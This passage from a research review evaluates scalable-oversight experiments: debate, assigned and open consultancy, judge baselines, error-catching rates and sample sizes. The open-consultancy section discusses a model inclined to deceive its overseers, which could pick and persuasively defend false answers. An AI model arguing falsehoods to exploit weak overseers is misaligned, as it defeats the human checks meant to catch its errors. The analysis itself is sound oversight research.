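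The general question may have contributed to the low initial accuracy. A participant who has just said that supersonic aircraft have never existed may pick the specific statement that matches that answer in order to be consistent. In that case, the probe would have partly produced the mistaken beliefs it was meant to measure.

A probe also depends on a correct answer key. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements from sources such as NASA, and no subject experts checked them. Their key marks as true the statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and thereby constrained an existing market. The false alternative is that the government funded exploratory research in the 1970s but dropped it after concluding that supersonic flight was not viable. The government did help pay for an American supersonic airliner, the Boeing 2707, until Congress ended the funding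 in 1971. Someone who knows this history might choose the supposedly false statement. The probe would count her as misinformed, and if the debate changed her answer, the experiment would record an improvement.

### Sorting people by their general beliefs

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They surveyed 650 people and selected 68 as judges: 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The judges assessed 121 factual claims with the help of GPT-4o, which acted either as two debaters or as an assigned consultant. Before each exchange, the judges said whether they thought the claim was true and how confident they were.

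The two groups started out almost equally accurate, although one might expect the sceptics to know much less about these claims. In the debate sessions, the mainstream judges' first answers were right 64.2% of the time and the sceptics' 62.0%. Someone can trust masks without knowing whether men or women tend to have more antibodies after exposure to the virus, the subject of one claim.

In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, by contrast, 61.7% of the debate-only judges who held the true general belief started with the right specific answer, compared with 20.0% of those who held the false one. The difference was so large because the specific statements were designed to follow from the general ones. A survey of general beliefs can therefore replace a separate check on each question only when the answers follow from those beliefs.

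Debate raised the judges' accuracy on COVID-19 claims from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate's lead in final accuracy was about ten points, but it falls to about eight after adjusting for the debate judges' slightly higher starting accuracy. For the sceptics, the same adjustment reduces debate's lead from about five points to two.

Comparing judges' first answers doesn't control for differences in skill. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The 51 had also had practice by then. Their first answers suggest that they knew little more about the claims than the full group, but they may have been better at evaluating arguments, which could explain part of debate's advantage.

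In the consultancy sessions, a correct first answer may also be weak evidence of knowledge. In 140 of these sessions, the judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. The judge ended with the right answer in only 49% of them. After the correction for guessing, about 37% of all correct first answers in consultancy reflect knowledge, so many of the judges who switched to the wrong answer had probably been guessing at first.

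### Probing model judges

Researchers can probe a model without most of these side effects. They can ask it the question in a separate conversation, so that the judge in the debate has no first answer to defend. They can also repeat the question many times, varying the wording and the order of the options, to see whether the model answers consistently.

Such probes often show that the judge already knows too much. Carro and colleagues' model judges, when given no instructions about what to believe, were right 79.6% of the time before any debate, and the most accurate, Gemini 3 Flash, started at 93%. Carro and colleagues think this knowledge probably explains why these judges were also more accurate than people after the debate.

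To create judges with something to learn, researchers instructed models to hold a true or a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 then started at 91% with the true belief and 13% with the false one. But a model playing someone who doubts supersonic aircraft still has what it learned about Concorde in training. The researchers also told the models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

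When told to hold the false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4% before the debate and 20% after it. The arguments may have persuaded it, or they may have given it a reason to stop pretending and use what it already knew. Its first answer can't show which happened, because an answer given in character measures how well the model follows the instruction rather than what it knows.

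## Which comparisons separate oversight from prior knowledge?

Suppose overseers answer 82% of questions correctly after reading debates. How good that is depends on what they would have scored without the debates. Researchers have used several baselines to estimate this.

In a hypothetical experiment with two-option questions, the overseers know 40% of the answers and have no idea about the rest. The model is right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of what the overseers know. After reading a debate, the overseers correctly answer 70% of the questions they didn't know, so they score 40 + 0.7 × 60 = 82%. In the table, overseers in both kinds of consultancy keep the answers they know and believe the consultant about everything else.

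| Baseline | Score | What beating it rules out | What could still explain the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided overseer | 70% | Overseers would have done as well without help | Deferring to the model |
| Model alone | 90% | Overseers accepted every answer | Knowing answers the model gets wrong |
| Assigned consultancy | 70% | Overseers believed whatever they read | Hearing both sides instead of one |
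| Open consultancy | 94% | Memory plus trust in the model's own choice | A protocol that shows overseers more evidence |
| Simulated answer-or-defer team | 94% | The same, calculated from these overseers' own first answers | Errors in measuring what they knew |

The debate beats two of these baselines by 12 points and loses to the other three, although it is the only condition in which anyone weighed an argument. An experimenter could therefore report the same result as a success or a failure, depending on which baseline they chose.

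### Why an assigned consultant is easy to beat

An assigned consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, so an overseer who always believes it will be right only half the time, however capable the model is. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that beating this baseline shows little except that hearing both sides is better than sometimes hearing only the wrong one.

A judge that agrees with the consultant too often weakens the baseline further. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, an untrained GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with the consultant 72% of the time. Since the consultant was right only half the time, the judge's accuracy could be at most 78%, even if it accepted every correct answer. The researchers retrained the judge to account for the consultant being wrong half the time, which made the comparison fairer.

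The advantage of assigned consultancy is that prior knowledge can't create a difference between the two protocols if researchers assign people to them at random, because both groups should know about equally many answers. Prior knowledge only shrinks the difference. In the example, debate is 20 points better on the questions overseers don't know, but 12 points better over all questions. If overseers knew 80% of the answers, the overall difference would be 4 points. The comparison is fair, but researchers can't use it to determine whether debate is better than simply trusting the model.

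### Adding the judge's own answers

Kenton and colleagues used language models as judges and added the unaided baseline by having each judge also answer the questions directly. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. The debaters were Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that was hidden from the judge. In the other six, the judge and debaters had the same information.

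| Task | Debate compared with assigned consultancy | Debate compared with the judge alone |
|---|---|---|
| Article hidden from the judge | Better | Better, except for Gemma 7B |
| Same information, text only | Better | Better for GPT-3.5, no clear difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro, worse for Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Same information, text and images | Better | No clear difference |

Debate beat assigned consultancy on every type of task, including those where judges did just as well by themselves, so the middle column alone doesn't show where debate helps. The right-hand column suggests that it mostly helped judges who were missing an article, and even they did better when they could read the article themselves.

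Gemini 1.5 Pro's result as a judge is weak evidence about oversight, because the model was judging copies of itself. Gemma 7B may have been too weak to follow the debates. Kenton and colleagues consider the two judges in between the most informative, and debate helped those judges little or not at all when no information was hidden from them.

They also read 24 debates that their strongest judge had got wrong. In 11 of the 12 about formal logic, the judge made a logical error of its own, often after the losing debater had identified the flaw. So the judge sometimes had the information it needed and failed to use it.

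### What open consultancy did to judges

Kenton and colleagues studied open consultancy by reusing their assigned consultancies, keeping only those in which the consultant had been assigned the answer it would have chosen. The consultant would have chosen correctly on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of questions with images.

The judges were about equally convinced whether the consultant's choice was right or wrong, as one would expect if they couldn't tell the difference. Their accuracy still looked respectable, but a judge who accepts 90% of the consultant's answers at random will be right 77% of the time if the consultant is right 84% of the time. On the hidden-article tasks, accuracy was higher in open consultancy than in debate.

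Judges were also worse at rejecting wrong answers in open consultancy than in assigned consultancy. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is because models make their own mistakes on harder questions, while assigned wrong answers cover easy and hard questions alike. If so, an experiment with assigned wrong answers will overstate how well overseers catch real mistakes. It will also overstate how often they already know the answer, since questions that are hard for models tend to be hard for judges too.

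### The argument for open consultancy

In *Open consultancy* (2024), Fabien Roger argued that researchers should use this protocol as their baseline instead of assigned consultancy. His version includes training, in which a model picks an answer and argues for it, a non-expert estimates how likely the answer is to be right, and the model gets that probability as its reward. After training, users take whichever answer the model picks.

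Roger's argument is meant to hold even for a model inclined to deceive its overseers. Let *c* be how convincing the model's best argument for the correct answer would be, and *i* the same for the incorrect answer. A model trained to be as convincing as possible will choose the correct answer whenever *c* > *i*, because that answer earns more reward.

One of his examples shows how open consultancy could beat debate. Suppose a non-expert reads only Spanish, and 2% of the available evidence is in Spanish. In a debate, she can judge 2% of the questions and has to guess on the others, so she is right about 51% of the time. But an open consultant that doesn't know which questions she can judge does best by always arguing for the truth, in case she can judge this one, so its answers will be right every time.

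A researcher who had worked on the earlier experiments explained in a reply to Roger why the experimenters had assigned answers at random. If people know a model is right 90% of the time, they can score 90% by deferring to it without supervising it. That also leaves only ten percentage points for protocols to differ by. The experimenters wanted to measure how much useful information each protocol gives the judge, which is easiest when the judge starts with none. The researcher suggested comparing open consultancy with an open form of debate, in which the model also chooses its answer.

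Another reply questioned whether *c* is greater than *i* in a consultancy. A capable consultant could give a non-expert equally plausible arguments that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational. The non-expert might accept either argument alone, but in a debate she would have to compare them. If false answers are at least as easy to defend as true ones, a deceptive consultant that can choose its answer could defend a false one every time. Random assignment would make it defend the truth half the time.

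Roger agreed that debate would probably work better for very capable models, and said that when this starts to matter is an empirical question. He gave a 70% chance that open consultancy with training would beat debate on the QuALITY stories. Kenton and colleagues didn't test that prediction, because they trained neither consultants nor debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compared debate with open consultancy but also did no training, so it doesn't test the prediction either.

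Open consultancy is the right comparison for someone deciding whether debate is worth the extra effort, since the obvious alternative is to ask one model for its best answer. But if both protocols score 94%, the tie is hard to interpret, because overseers may have evaluated the arguments in both or deferred in both.

### Measuring the reward for honesty

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose to stop scoring the judge's accuracy. They describe a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer to school mathematics problems more than 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would beat most protocols on accuracy while providing no oversight.

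Their alternative, the *agent score difference*, measures how much better a model does by arguing for the truth. The researchers run the protocol twice on each question, once with the model arguing for the true answer and once for the false one. Each time, they record the probability that the judge gives to the answer the model defended:

*ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)*

If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 when the model defends it, and the false answer a probability of 0.6 when the model defends that instead, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6 ≈ 0.29. The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1 because they come from separate conversations. Under OpenTrust, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero, so blind trust no longer counts as success.

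Prior knowledge still affects the difference, however. A judge who is 95% sure of the right answer and ignores the model would produce a difference of log 0.95 − log 0.05 ≈ 2.9. The model gains by telling the truth only because the judge already believes it. The protocol's own contribution is the increase in the difference over a judge who sees no arguments.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues included such a judge in a small experiment with 100 school mathematics problems and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Their version of the score can't become infinite and equals twice the difference between the two probabilities.

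| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 |
| Assigned consultancy (four versions) | 0.28–0.37 |
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37–1.42 |

Debate's lead over consultancy is at least five times its lead over the judge alone. When the scores are converted back into probabilities, the judge gave the right answer an average probability of 81% before hearing anything and 84–86% after a debate. Most of debate's high score therefore came from what the judge could already work out.

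The measure is most useful for choosing a training method, since training pushes a model towards whatever earns reward. It depends on models being able to imitate a dishonest model when researchers tell them to, a limitation Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge. It also doesn't show how often overseers would catch the mistakes a model makes while trying to answer correctly.

### Simulating a team that never reads the arguments

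With a knowledge probe, an experimenter can calculate what the overseers would have scored with the answer-or-defer strategy. For each overseer and question, she uses the overseer's first answer if the overseer was confident enough, and the model's answer otherwise. She should fix the confidence threshold in advance or choose it using other questions, because picking the best threshold afterwards would inflate the simulated team's score.

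*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* gives a more general version of this comparison. Its baseline is the score of the human alone or the AI alone, whichever is higher. Its benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees both recommendations and always follows the one more likely to be right. The framework distinguishes two reasons why real teams usually fall short of the benchmark: they follow the AI too often or too rarely, or they follow it on the wrong questions.

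For example, suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 two-option questions, of which the AI has 70 right and the person 30. The person overrides the AI 30 times, which matches the number of questions it has wrong, but she is right on only 10 of those. She also gets 50 right by following the AI, for a total of 60, when always following it would have given her 70. Telling her to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, wouldn't address the main problem, which is that she can't tell when it is wrong.

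In an oversight experiment, the researcher can calculate the benchmark from first answers and confidence alone, so it excludes anything the overseers learned from the arguments. If the overseers beat that benchmark by more than chance can explain, they must have gained something from the protocol that was in neither their memory nor the model's bare answer.

This comparison requires the overseer's first answer, the model's own answer and the final verdict for every question. Few experiments have recorded all three. Carro and colleagues collected first answers but did not report which statements the debating model would have chosen. They reasoned that a debater also needs other abilities, such as arguing persuasively for something it knows is false. Kenton and colleagues had their judges' direct answers and the model's own choices, which was enough to simulate such a team of models.

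The simulated team also knows which answer the model prefers, which gives it an unfair advantage over judges in an ordinary debate. Kenton and colleagues studied an "open debate" in which one debater defends the model's choice, but they identified that debater only afterwards, using existing transcripts. To make the comparison fair, an experimenter should tell the judges which debater is defending the model's choice.

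### Splitting the results

Even the best baseline gives only one number. To see what produces it, the experimenter can sort judgments by the overseer's first answer, the overseer's final answer, and whether the model's own answer was right. Suppose the overseers in the example make 1,000 judgments, this time with the model's own answer marked in each debate. Sorting them might give these results.

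| What the overseer knew | Model's own answer | Judgments | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the answer | Right | 360 | 360 |
| Knew the answer | Wrong | 40 | 40 |
| Did not know | Right | 540 | 486 |
| Did not know | Wrong | 60 | 36 |

The last row gives the *uninformed error-catching rate*, 36 out of 60, or 60%. The row above it gives the rate at which uninformed overseers rejected right answers, 54 out of 540, or 10%. Someone who rejected answers at random would have the same rate in both rows. The uninformed overseers were six times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, so they clearly learned something from the debate.

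Overall accuracy is 92.2%, about two points above the model alone but below the 94% the same overseers would have reached by deferring to the model whenever they didn't know the answer. They fell short of 94% because they caught 36 errors but rejected 54 right answers. When the model is right nine times as often as it is wrong, overseers improve on deference only if they reject wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which they reject right ones. Accuracy alone would therefore hide these overseers' real ability to spot errors, and in other cases it can hide that overseers lack this ability.

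Whether it is worse to endorse wrong answers or to reject right ones depends on how people use the verdicts. A hospital that sends rejected answers to a specialist might accept 54 needless checks to catch 36 errors. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* argues that endorsing wrong answers is worse when the verdicts are used for training, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable. In the three pairings where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that judges endorsed was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than with open consultancy, and the share of right answers they rejected was about the same.

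Researchers who study everyday reliance on AI use similar pairs of rates. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews this work and defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also take the person's first answer into account, using two measures:

- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of people who keep a right first answer when the AI's advice is wrong.
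- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of people who give up a wrong first answer when the AI's advice is right.

These measures suit their purpose but are a poor guide to oversight. Someone who keeps the answers she knows and defers on everything else gets a perfect score on relative AI reliance. On relative self-reliance, she loses points only when she gives up a lucky guess. Both measures also leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed at the start, since reliance can't be inferred from agreement. On a two-option question, this excludes everyone who began with the same wrong answer as the model. They are among the people an oversight protocol most needs to help.

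### How many judgments are enough?

Only 60 of the 1,000 judgments in the table show whether uninformed overseers can catch errors. This follows from multiplying the 60% of questions they don't know by the 10% that the model gets wrong. If the true catch rate is near 50%, the standard error is

*√(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) ≈ 0.065*

or 6.5 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is then about 13 points in either direction, so a measured rate of 60% would be compatible with guessing.

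A researcher would need about 190 useful cases, or more than 3,000 judgments, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a catch rate of 60% from one of 50%. To show that one protocol reaches 60% and another 50%, she would need about 390 useful cases, or about 6,500 judgments, for each protocol. The whole human experiment by Carro and colleagues had 507 judgments.

The figure of 60 is based on the assumption that the overseers' knowledge and the model's errors are independent. If people and models tend to fail on the same questions, more of the model's errors fall on questions the overseers don't know. If this tendency is as strong as in Shi and colleagues' data, 24 errors would fall on known questions and 76 on unknown ones.

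Repeated questions have the opposite effect. Suppose the 1,000 judgments come from ten people answering each of 100 questions. The model then makes only ten different mistakes, with about six uninformed overseers for each. If some mistakes are much easier to spot than others, verdicts on the same mistake will be correlated. With a correlation of 0.2, the 60 cases carry about as much information as 30 independent ones, and the standard error rises to about 9 points. Adding new questions therefore improves precision more than adding overseers for the same ones.

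More accurate models produce fewer useful cases. With a model that is right 98% of the time, 1,000 judgments would include only 12. The researcher can run the model first and deliberately include more of the questions it gets wrong. If half the questions are model errors, she gets 300 useful cases. But deferring to the model then works only half the time, and overseers who notice this will become more suspicious than they would be in practice. She can report results separately for the model's right and wrong answers and recalculate overall accuracy for a realistic share of errors, but this doesn't correct for the overseers' added suspicion.

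### Why not drop every question answered correctly at first?

Experimenters can try to remove prior knowledge by discarding every judgment where the overseer's first answer was right. This removes everyone who knew the answer, but it also removes people who guessed correctly. The remaining judgments come from people who guessed wrong or held a mistaken belief.

Suppose overseers answer 100 two-option questions. They know 20 of the answers, are misinformed about another 20 and guess on the remaining 60, so they get 50 right. The experimenter keeps only the 50 questions they got wrong, which consist of 20 mistaken beliefs and 30 unlucky guesses. If the overseers answer these again without help, making new guesses where they guessed before, they will get about 15 of the 30 guesses right. Accuracy on the 50 questions rises from 0% to 30%, although nobody has learned anything. This is regression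 to the mean, which occurs because the experimenter selected the questions on which the overseers had guessed unluckily.

Comparing two protocols on these questions avoids some of the problem, since chance should help both groups equally. But the comparison favors a protocol that makes people change their minds, whether or not they have good reason to. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, keeping only the judges who started with the wrong answer would make consultancy look slightly better than debate, because 41% of consultancy judges corrected themselves, compared with 35% of debate judges. This would hide how much more often consultancy judges abandoned right answers than debate judges did.

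Confidence ratings allow a more even-handed selection. The experimenter can count overseers as uninformed if they gave their first answer, right or wrong, a probability between, say, 50% and 65%. This keeps both lucky and unlucky guessers, so their accuracy starts near 50% and stays there if the protocol has no effect. She can analyse confidently wrong overseers separately. The threshold is arbitrary, so she should check that the result holds for several. Carro and colleagues divided their judges at the median confidence, at 50 and at 70. Each time, the less confident judges gained about four points more from debate than the others, but the differences were not statistically significant.

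Another option is to probe each overseer twice before the protocol begins, rewording the question or reordering the options the second time. The experimenter uses the first probe to choose which judgments to keep and the second as the baseline for measuring improvement. In the example with 100 questions, accuracy would rise from 0% to 30% between the two probes, then stay at 30% after a useless protocol. The two answers may not be independent, because people who remember their first guess may repeat it. Mixing the second probes in with other questions, or asking them on another day, would help.

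Both methods discard data, which is costly when only a few dozen cases matter. A statistical model can use all of the judgments at once. For example, the experimenter could predict whether an overseer rejects the model's answer with a logistic regression:

*log-odds of rejecting = a + b × wrong + c × debate + d × (wrong × debate) + person + question*

Here *wrong* is 1 if the model's answer is wrong, and *debate* is 1 if the overseer saw a debate instead of an open consultancy. The *person* term accounts for differences in how suspicious overseers are, and the *question* term for differences in how plausible the answers look. If debate merely makes overseers more suspicious, *c* will be positive and *d* will be near zero. A positive *d* means that debate raises the log-odds of rejecting a wrong answer more than those of rejecting a right one.

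The person and question terms don't capture what a particular person knows about a particular question, so the regression should also include the first answer and its confidence, and allow *d* to differ between informed and uninformed overseers. The value of *d* for uninformed overseers is the one relevant to oversight. It still depends on how accurate the probe is, because an overseer who knew the answer but reported 50% confidence would be classed as uninformed, and the analysis would again count her prior knowledge as a success of the protocol.

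## What happens when overseers do not know the answer but can see the model's?

An overseer who knows none of the answers can either accept the model's answer or try to check it. Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments that put people close to this position. They asked questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, each with two possible answers. They chose the questions so that the model was right on exactly 75% of them, and told participants that it was usually right but sometimes wrong.

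Accepting every answer would therefore score 75%. Participants who knew a tenth of the answers and deferred on the rest would score about 77.5%, if the model's errors were independent of what they knew. Participants could correct too few errors from memory to make up for the ones they accepted without thinking.

The researchers were concerned about two biases. *Automation bias* is a tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to information that contradicts it, so an overseer may never look for evidence against the model. *Confirmation bias* is a more general tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, so even an overseer who looks hard for such evidence may interpret whatever she finds as support for the model.

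### A conversation with the model

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, one from each subject. They first gave a probability for each answer. Then they talked to OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 for as long as they liked, without using other sources, and gave their final probabilities. Their instructions included techniques that participants in the first sandwiching experiment had recommended, such as resetting the conversation and asking again. Half also read two arguments by the model, one for each answer, before the conversation.

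| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Participants before the conversation | 55% |
| Model alone | 75% |
| Participants after the conversation | 69% |
| Participants after reading both arguments and having the conversation | 73% |

The model helped participants, but they would have done at least as well by accepting its answers. Participants who only had the conversation scored significantly lower than the model (p = 0.003), but those who also read the arguments did not score significantly lower (p = 0.37). Offering half the participants a £6 bonus for good questioning made no significant difference.

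Each participant had one question that the model got wrong when the researchers asked it directly. Participants answered 72 of these 192 questions correctly (37.5%), fewer than they would have by guessing at random. Their overall accuracy was 71%, so they must also have missed about 100 of the 576 questions that the model got right (18%). They were about twice as likely to disagree with the model when it was wrong, which suggests they could distinguish good answers from bad ones to some extent. But the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, so they lost more correct answers by disagreeing with the model than they gained.

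Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which the participant ended up right and the model had been wrong, along with the participants' notes.

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| The participant got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both | 40 |
| The model supported the right answer this time | 20 |
| The participant learned nothing useful | 6 |
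| The participant apparently entered the opposite of what they meant | 4 |
| The participant already knew the answer | 1 |
| The participant broke the rules and asked an outside source | 1 |

Only one of the 72 participants reported already knowing the answer, so the choice of questions seems to have worked. Participants may have known slightly more than they reported, since the correction for guessing implies that they knew about 10% of the answers. If the model's errors were independent of their knowledge, they would have known the answers to about 19 of the 192 questions it got wrong. Perhaps some had hunches that they wouldn't have called knowledge, or mostly knew things that the model also knew.

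The 20 cases in which the model supported the right answer aren't good examples of oversight, because the participant had no error to catch. "The model's own answer" was also not entirely fixed, because it varied with the wording of the question and with chance. The best evidence of checking comes from the 40 cases in the first row, about a fifth of all the questions the model got wrong. Even in those cases, having only two options made the task easier, because a participant who caught the model contradicting itself could pick the other answer without understanding why it was right. That wouldn't work with four options.

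The researchers also tested whether a model could learn from people's questioning. For each participant, they showed GPT-3.5 one of that person's conversations and told it to imitate the person's strategy on 72 new questions. GPT-3.5 normally scored 75% on these questions, and its best score after seeing a conversation was 84.9%. That conversation came from someone who had held particularly long ones. Recchia and colleagues think those conversations mainly taught the model to reconsider its first answer, much as asking a model to reason step by step does. Luck may also have raised the score, since it was the best of 192 attempts.

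### Did it help to see both arguments?

The arguments made participants more cautious. The odds they gave to the model's answer rose about fivefold on average among those who only had the conversation, and about threefold among those who had also read the arguments. Participants who had read the arguments were also more accurate when the model was wrong (p < 0.001), without a comparable loss of accuracy when it was right. Kenton and colleagues saw a similar gain with model judges, but those judges became worse at accepting right answers.

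This is the most encouraging result in either experiment, because the purpose of oversight is to catch errors. But the researchers had not planned this analysis, and the difference in overall improvement between the groups was not significant. The four-point lead in final accuracy has a margin of error of about six points, so the true effect could range from a small loss to a gain of about ten points. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit from this very simple form of debate.

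### Twenty minutes of web research

Participants in the first experiment spent only about seven minutes on each question and had nothing to check the model's claims against. For the main experiment, Recchia and colleagues therefore hired 106 freelancers who had already done a short version of the task, and paid them $17.50 per question. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks. The model was now gpt-4-0613, which answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly.

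For each question, participants gave an initial probability, read the model's answer and reasoning, and revised their probability. They then searched the web for about 20 minutes without AI tools, recording their screens as they did so, and gave a final probability. The researchers had reworded the law and surgery questions so that a search wouldn't bring up the originals.

Half the participants also received research guidance, six questions that the same model wrote to help them test its answer. One problem, for example, asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed only in whether they used *klaku* or *krixa*. The guidance gave high priority to looking up both words, but it also suggested checking the phrase for "at the funeral", which was the same in both options.

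Participants with guidance were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it (p = 0.19). Neither group beat the model's 75%. Scores varied so little between people that guidance is unlikely to improve accuracy by much more than one percentage point on these 48 questions. But the model made only 12 different mistakes, so the result may not hold for others.

The guidance may have failed because it wasn't very good. For the 12 questions the model got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions would probably lead a non-expert in a helpful direction. Even among those the model had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. A model that has misinterpreted a problem may be unable to identify which of its claims are doubtful.

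Guidance may also have distracted people. The first 67 participants did slightly worse with it than without it (72% compared with 74%, p = 0.027). The other 39 did not, but they worked under different instructions and earned $15 extra for each correct answer. The second group was so small that it is hard to tell whether these changes explain the difference.

### More confident in wrong answers

On average, web research made participants more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, and the bonus didn't prevent this. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research gave them some useful information.

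Many participants took a lack of contrary evidence as support for the model's answer. One wrote that there was no information "which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI", and concluded that the AI must be right. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias. They suggest that finding support for any of the model's claims made participants more confident in its final answer, although a mostly accurate explanation can still end in the wrong answer.

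It can be reasonable to become more confident after finding nothing. Suppose an overseer starts out 75% sure that the model is right, and her research would reveal a contradiction for 40% of its wrong answers and none of its right ones. If she finds no contradiction, her confidence should rise to

*0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6) ≈ 83%*

Her confidence rises for 60% of the wrong answers. For the other 40%, she finds a contradiction and her confidence drops to zero. Her average confidence in wrong answers therefore falls from 75% to 50%.

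Research will sometimes mislead someone who weighs evidence correctly, but on average it won't make her more confident in wrong answers. The average rise in confidence in the experiment is therefore better evidence of a problem than any single participant's explanation.

Confirmation bias is only one possible explanation for this. Some participants may have overestimated how likely they were to find a mistake if there was one, and so read too much into finding nothing. Others may have started out trusting the model too little, given that it was right three quarters of the time, and deferred to it once their own research got nowhere. One participant, who had struggled to understand a legal question, wrote of having "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided", which sounds more like giving up than favouring confirming evidence. Under all three explanations, the overseer endorses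 the error more strongly after 20 minutes of work.

### The people who never saw the model's answer

The extended version of the paper also describes ten people who answered the same 48 questions using only web searches. Their average accuracy was 73%, about the same as in the two groups that saw the model's answers.

| Group | Participants | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
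| Web research only | 10 | 73% | 12 points |
| Model's answer and web research | 106, together with the next group | 74% | 4 points |
| Model's answer, guidance and web research | 106, together with the previous group | 73% | 6 points |

Individual scores varied much more among those who worked alone. Two of the ten scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment. Two others scored 50% and 58.3%, lower than 98% of them. This would happen if seeing the model's answer pulled everyone towards its score of 75%, helping weak researchers and holding back strong ones.

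The comparison also suggests that participants could have done better. If the errors of people working alone were independent of the model's, at least one of them, the person or the model, would have been right on about 93% of the questions. People who had both the model's answer and the web came no closer to 93% than people who had only one of these.

Ten people are too few to be sure of any of this. The margin of error on their average is about nine points, and the researchers recruited them separately instead of assigning them at random. A larger experiment with random assignment would show whether seeing the answer first makes people worse at research.

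These ten people also show that "not knowing the answer" meant something different in the main experiment. Participants there initially gave the right answer a probability of only about 54%, but many could find it with 20 minutes and a search engine. Their failure to beat the model is more disappointing because they had a way to correct it that overseers of a superhuman system might not have.

### How far the results generalise

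Recchia and colleagues tested only simple protocols and write that their results are only weak evidence about how promising scalable oversight is more broadly. Neither experiment included a debate in which the two sides could answer each other. Both models date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones. A better model would probably write better guidance, but it would also make fewer mistakes, and those might be harder to find.

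The results fit a wider pattern. The paper cites a review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Teams usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger partner, and better than either alone when the human was stronger. An overseer of a highly capable model would be the weaker partner.

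The problem persists with newer models. Shi and colleagues compared people's answers to safety-related questions with and without AI help. In one set-up, Claude Sonnet suggested up to three answers with reasons. In another, Gemini split the question into parts and filled in those it was confident about.

| Accuracy of people's combined answers | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Questions Claude Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
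| Questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

On questions the models got right, help raised accuracy by 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 points with Gemini. Overall accuracy therefore barely changed, even though people corrected far fewer of the models' errors. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison is observational, so the help may not have caused the whole difference.

Deference can't fully explain the drop. Sonnet's suggestions appeared in random order, without its ranking or confidence, so people couldn't simply pick the answer it ranked first. When that answer was wrong and another suggestion was right, those who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on one set of questions about deception and 16% on another about values, which is worse than choosing from the list at random. People seem to have been convinced by the same wrong answers that Sonnet ranked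 first.

### Has any protocol beaten open consultancy with human judges?

Recchia and colleagues wrote that they knew of no published test in which an oversight protocol had beaten open consultancy when the judges were human and the consultant was a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). There still appears to be none as of December 2026, although several studies have come close to making this comparison.

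The two recent debate experiments with human judges, by Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues, both compared debate with assigned consultancy, not with the model's own choice. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, someone who simply accepted the choice of Claude Opus 4.5 would probably have been more accurate than every group of human judges. The best human result came from combining several judges' answers after a debate and giving more weight to confident ones, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. The models tested as judges, which were weaker than Opus 4.5, were right about 80% of the time on the same statements before any debate.

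*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compared debate with open consultancy but used only language models as judges, so its results may not apply to human judges.

Jain and colleagues came closest to a positive result with human judges. They had people check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. A separate AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers showed different groups different parts of this output and looked at the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident.

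People who saw only the search results and quotations were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for people without help (p = 0.023). They also did significantly better than people who saw the fact-checker's verdict and confidence (p = 0.043) or a one-turn debate (p = 0.003). The quotations helped when the fact-checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding its reasoning and verdict helped people even more when it was right, but made them less accurate than unaided people when it was wrong.

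Hiding the model's conclusion and showing only its evidence is a promising way to reduce deference. It also fits the earlier experiments with hidden stories, in which judges did best with quotations alone. But there are several reasons not to count this as a win over open consultancy:

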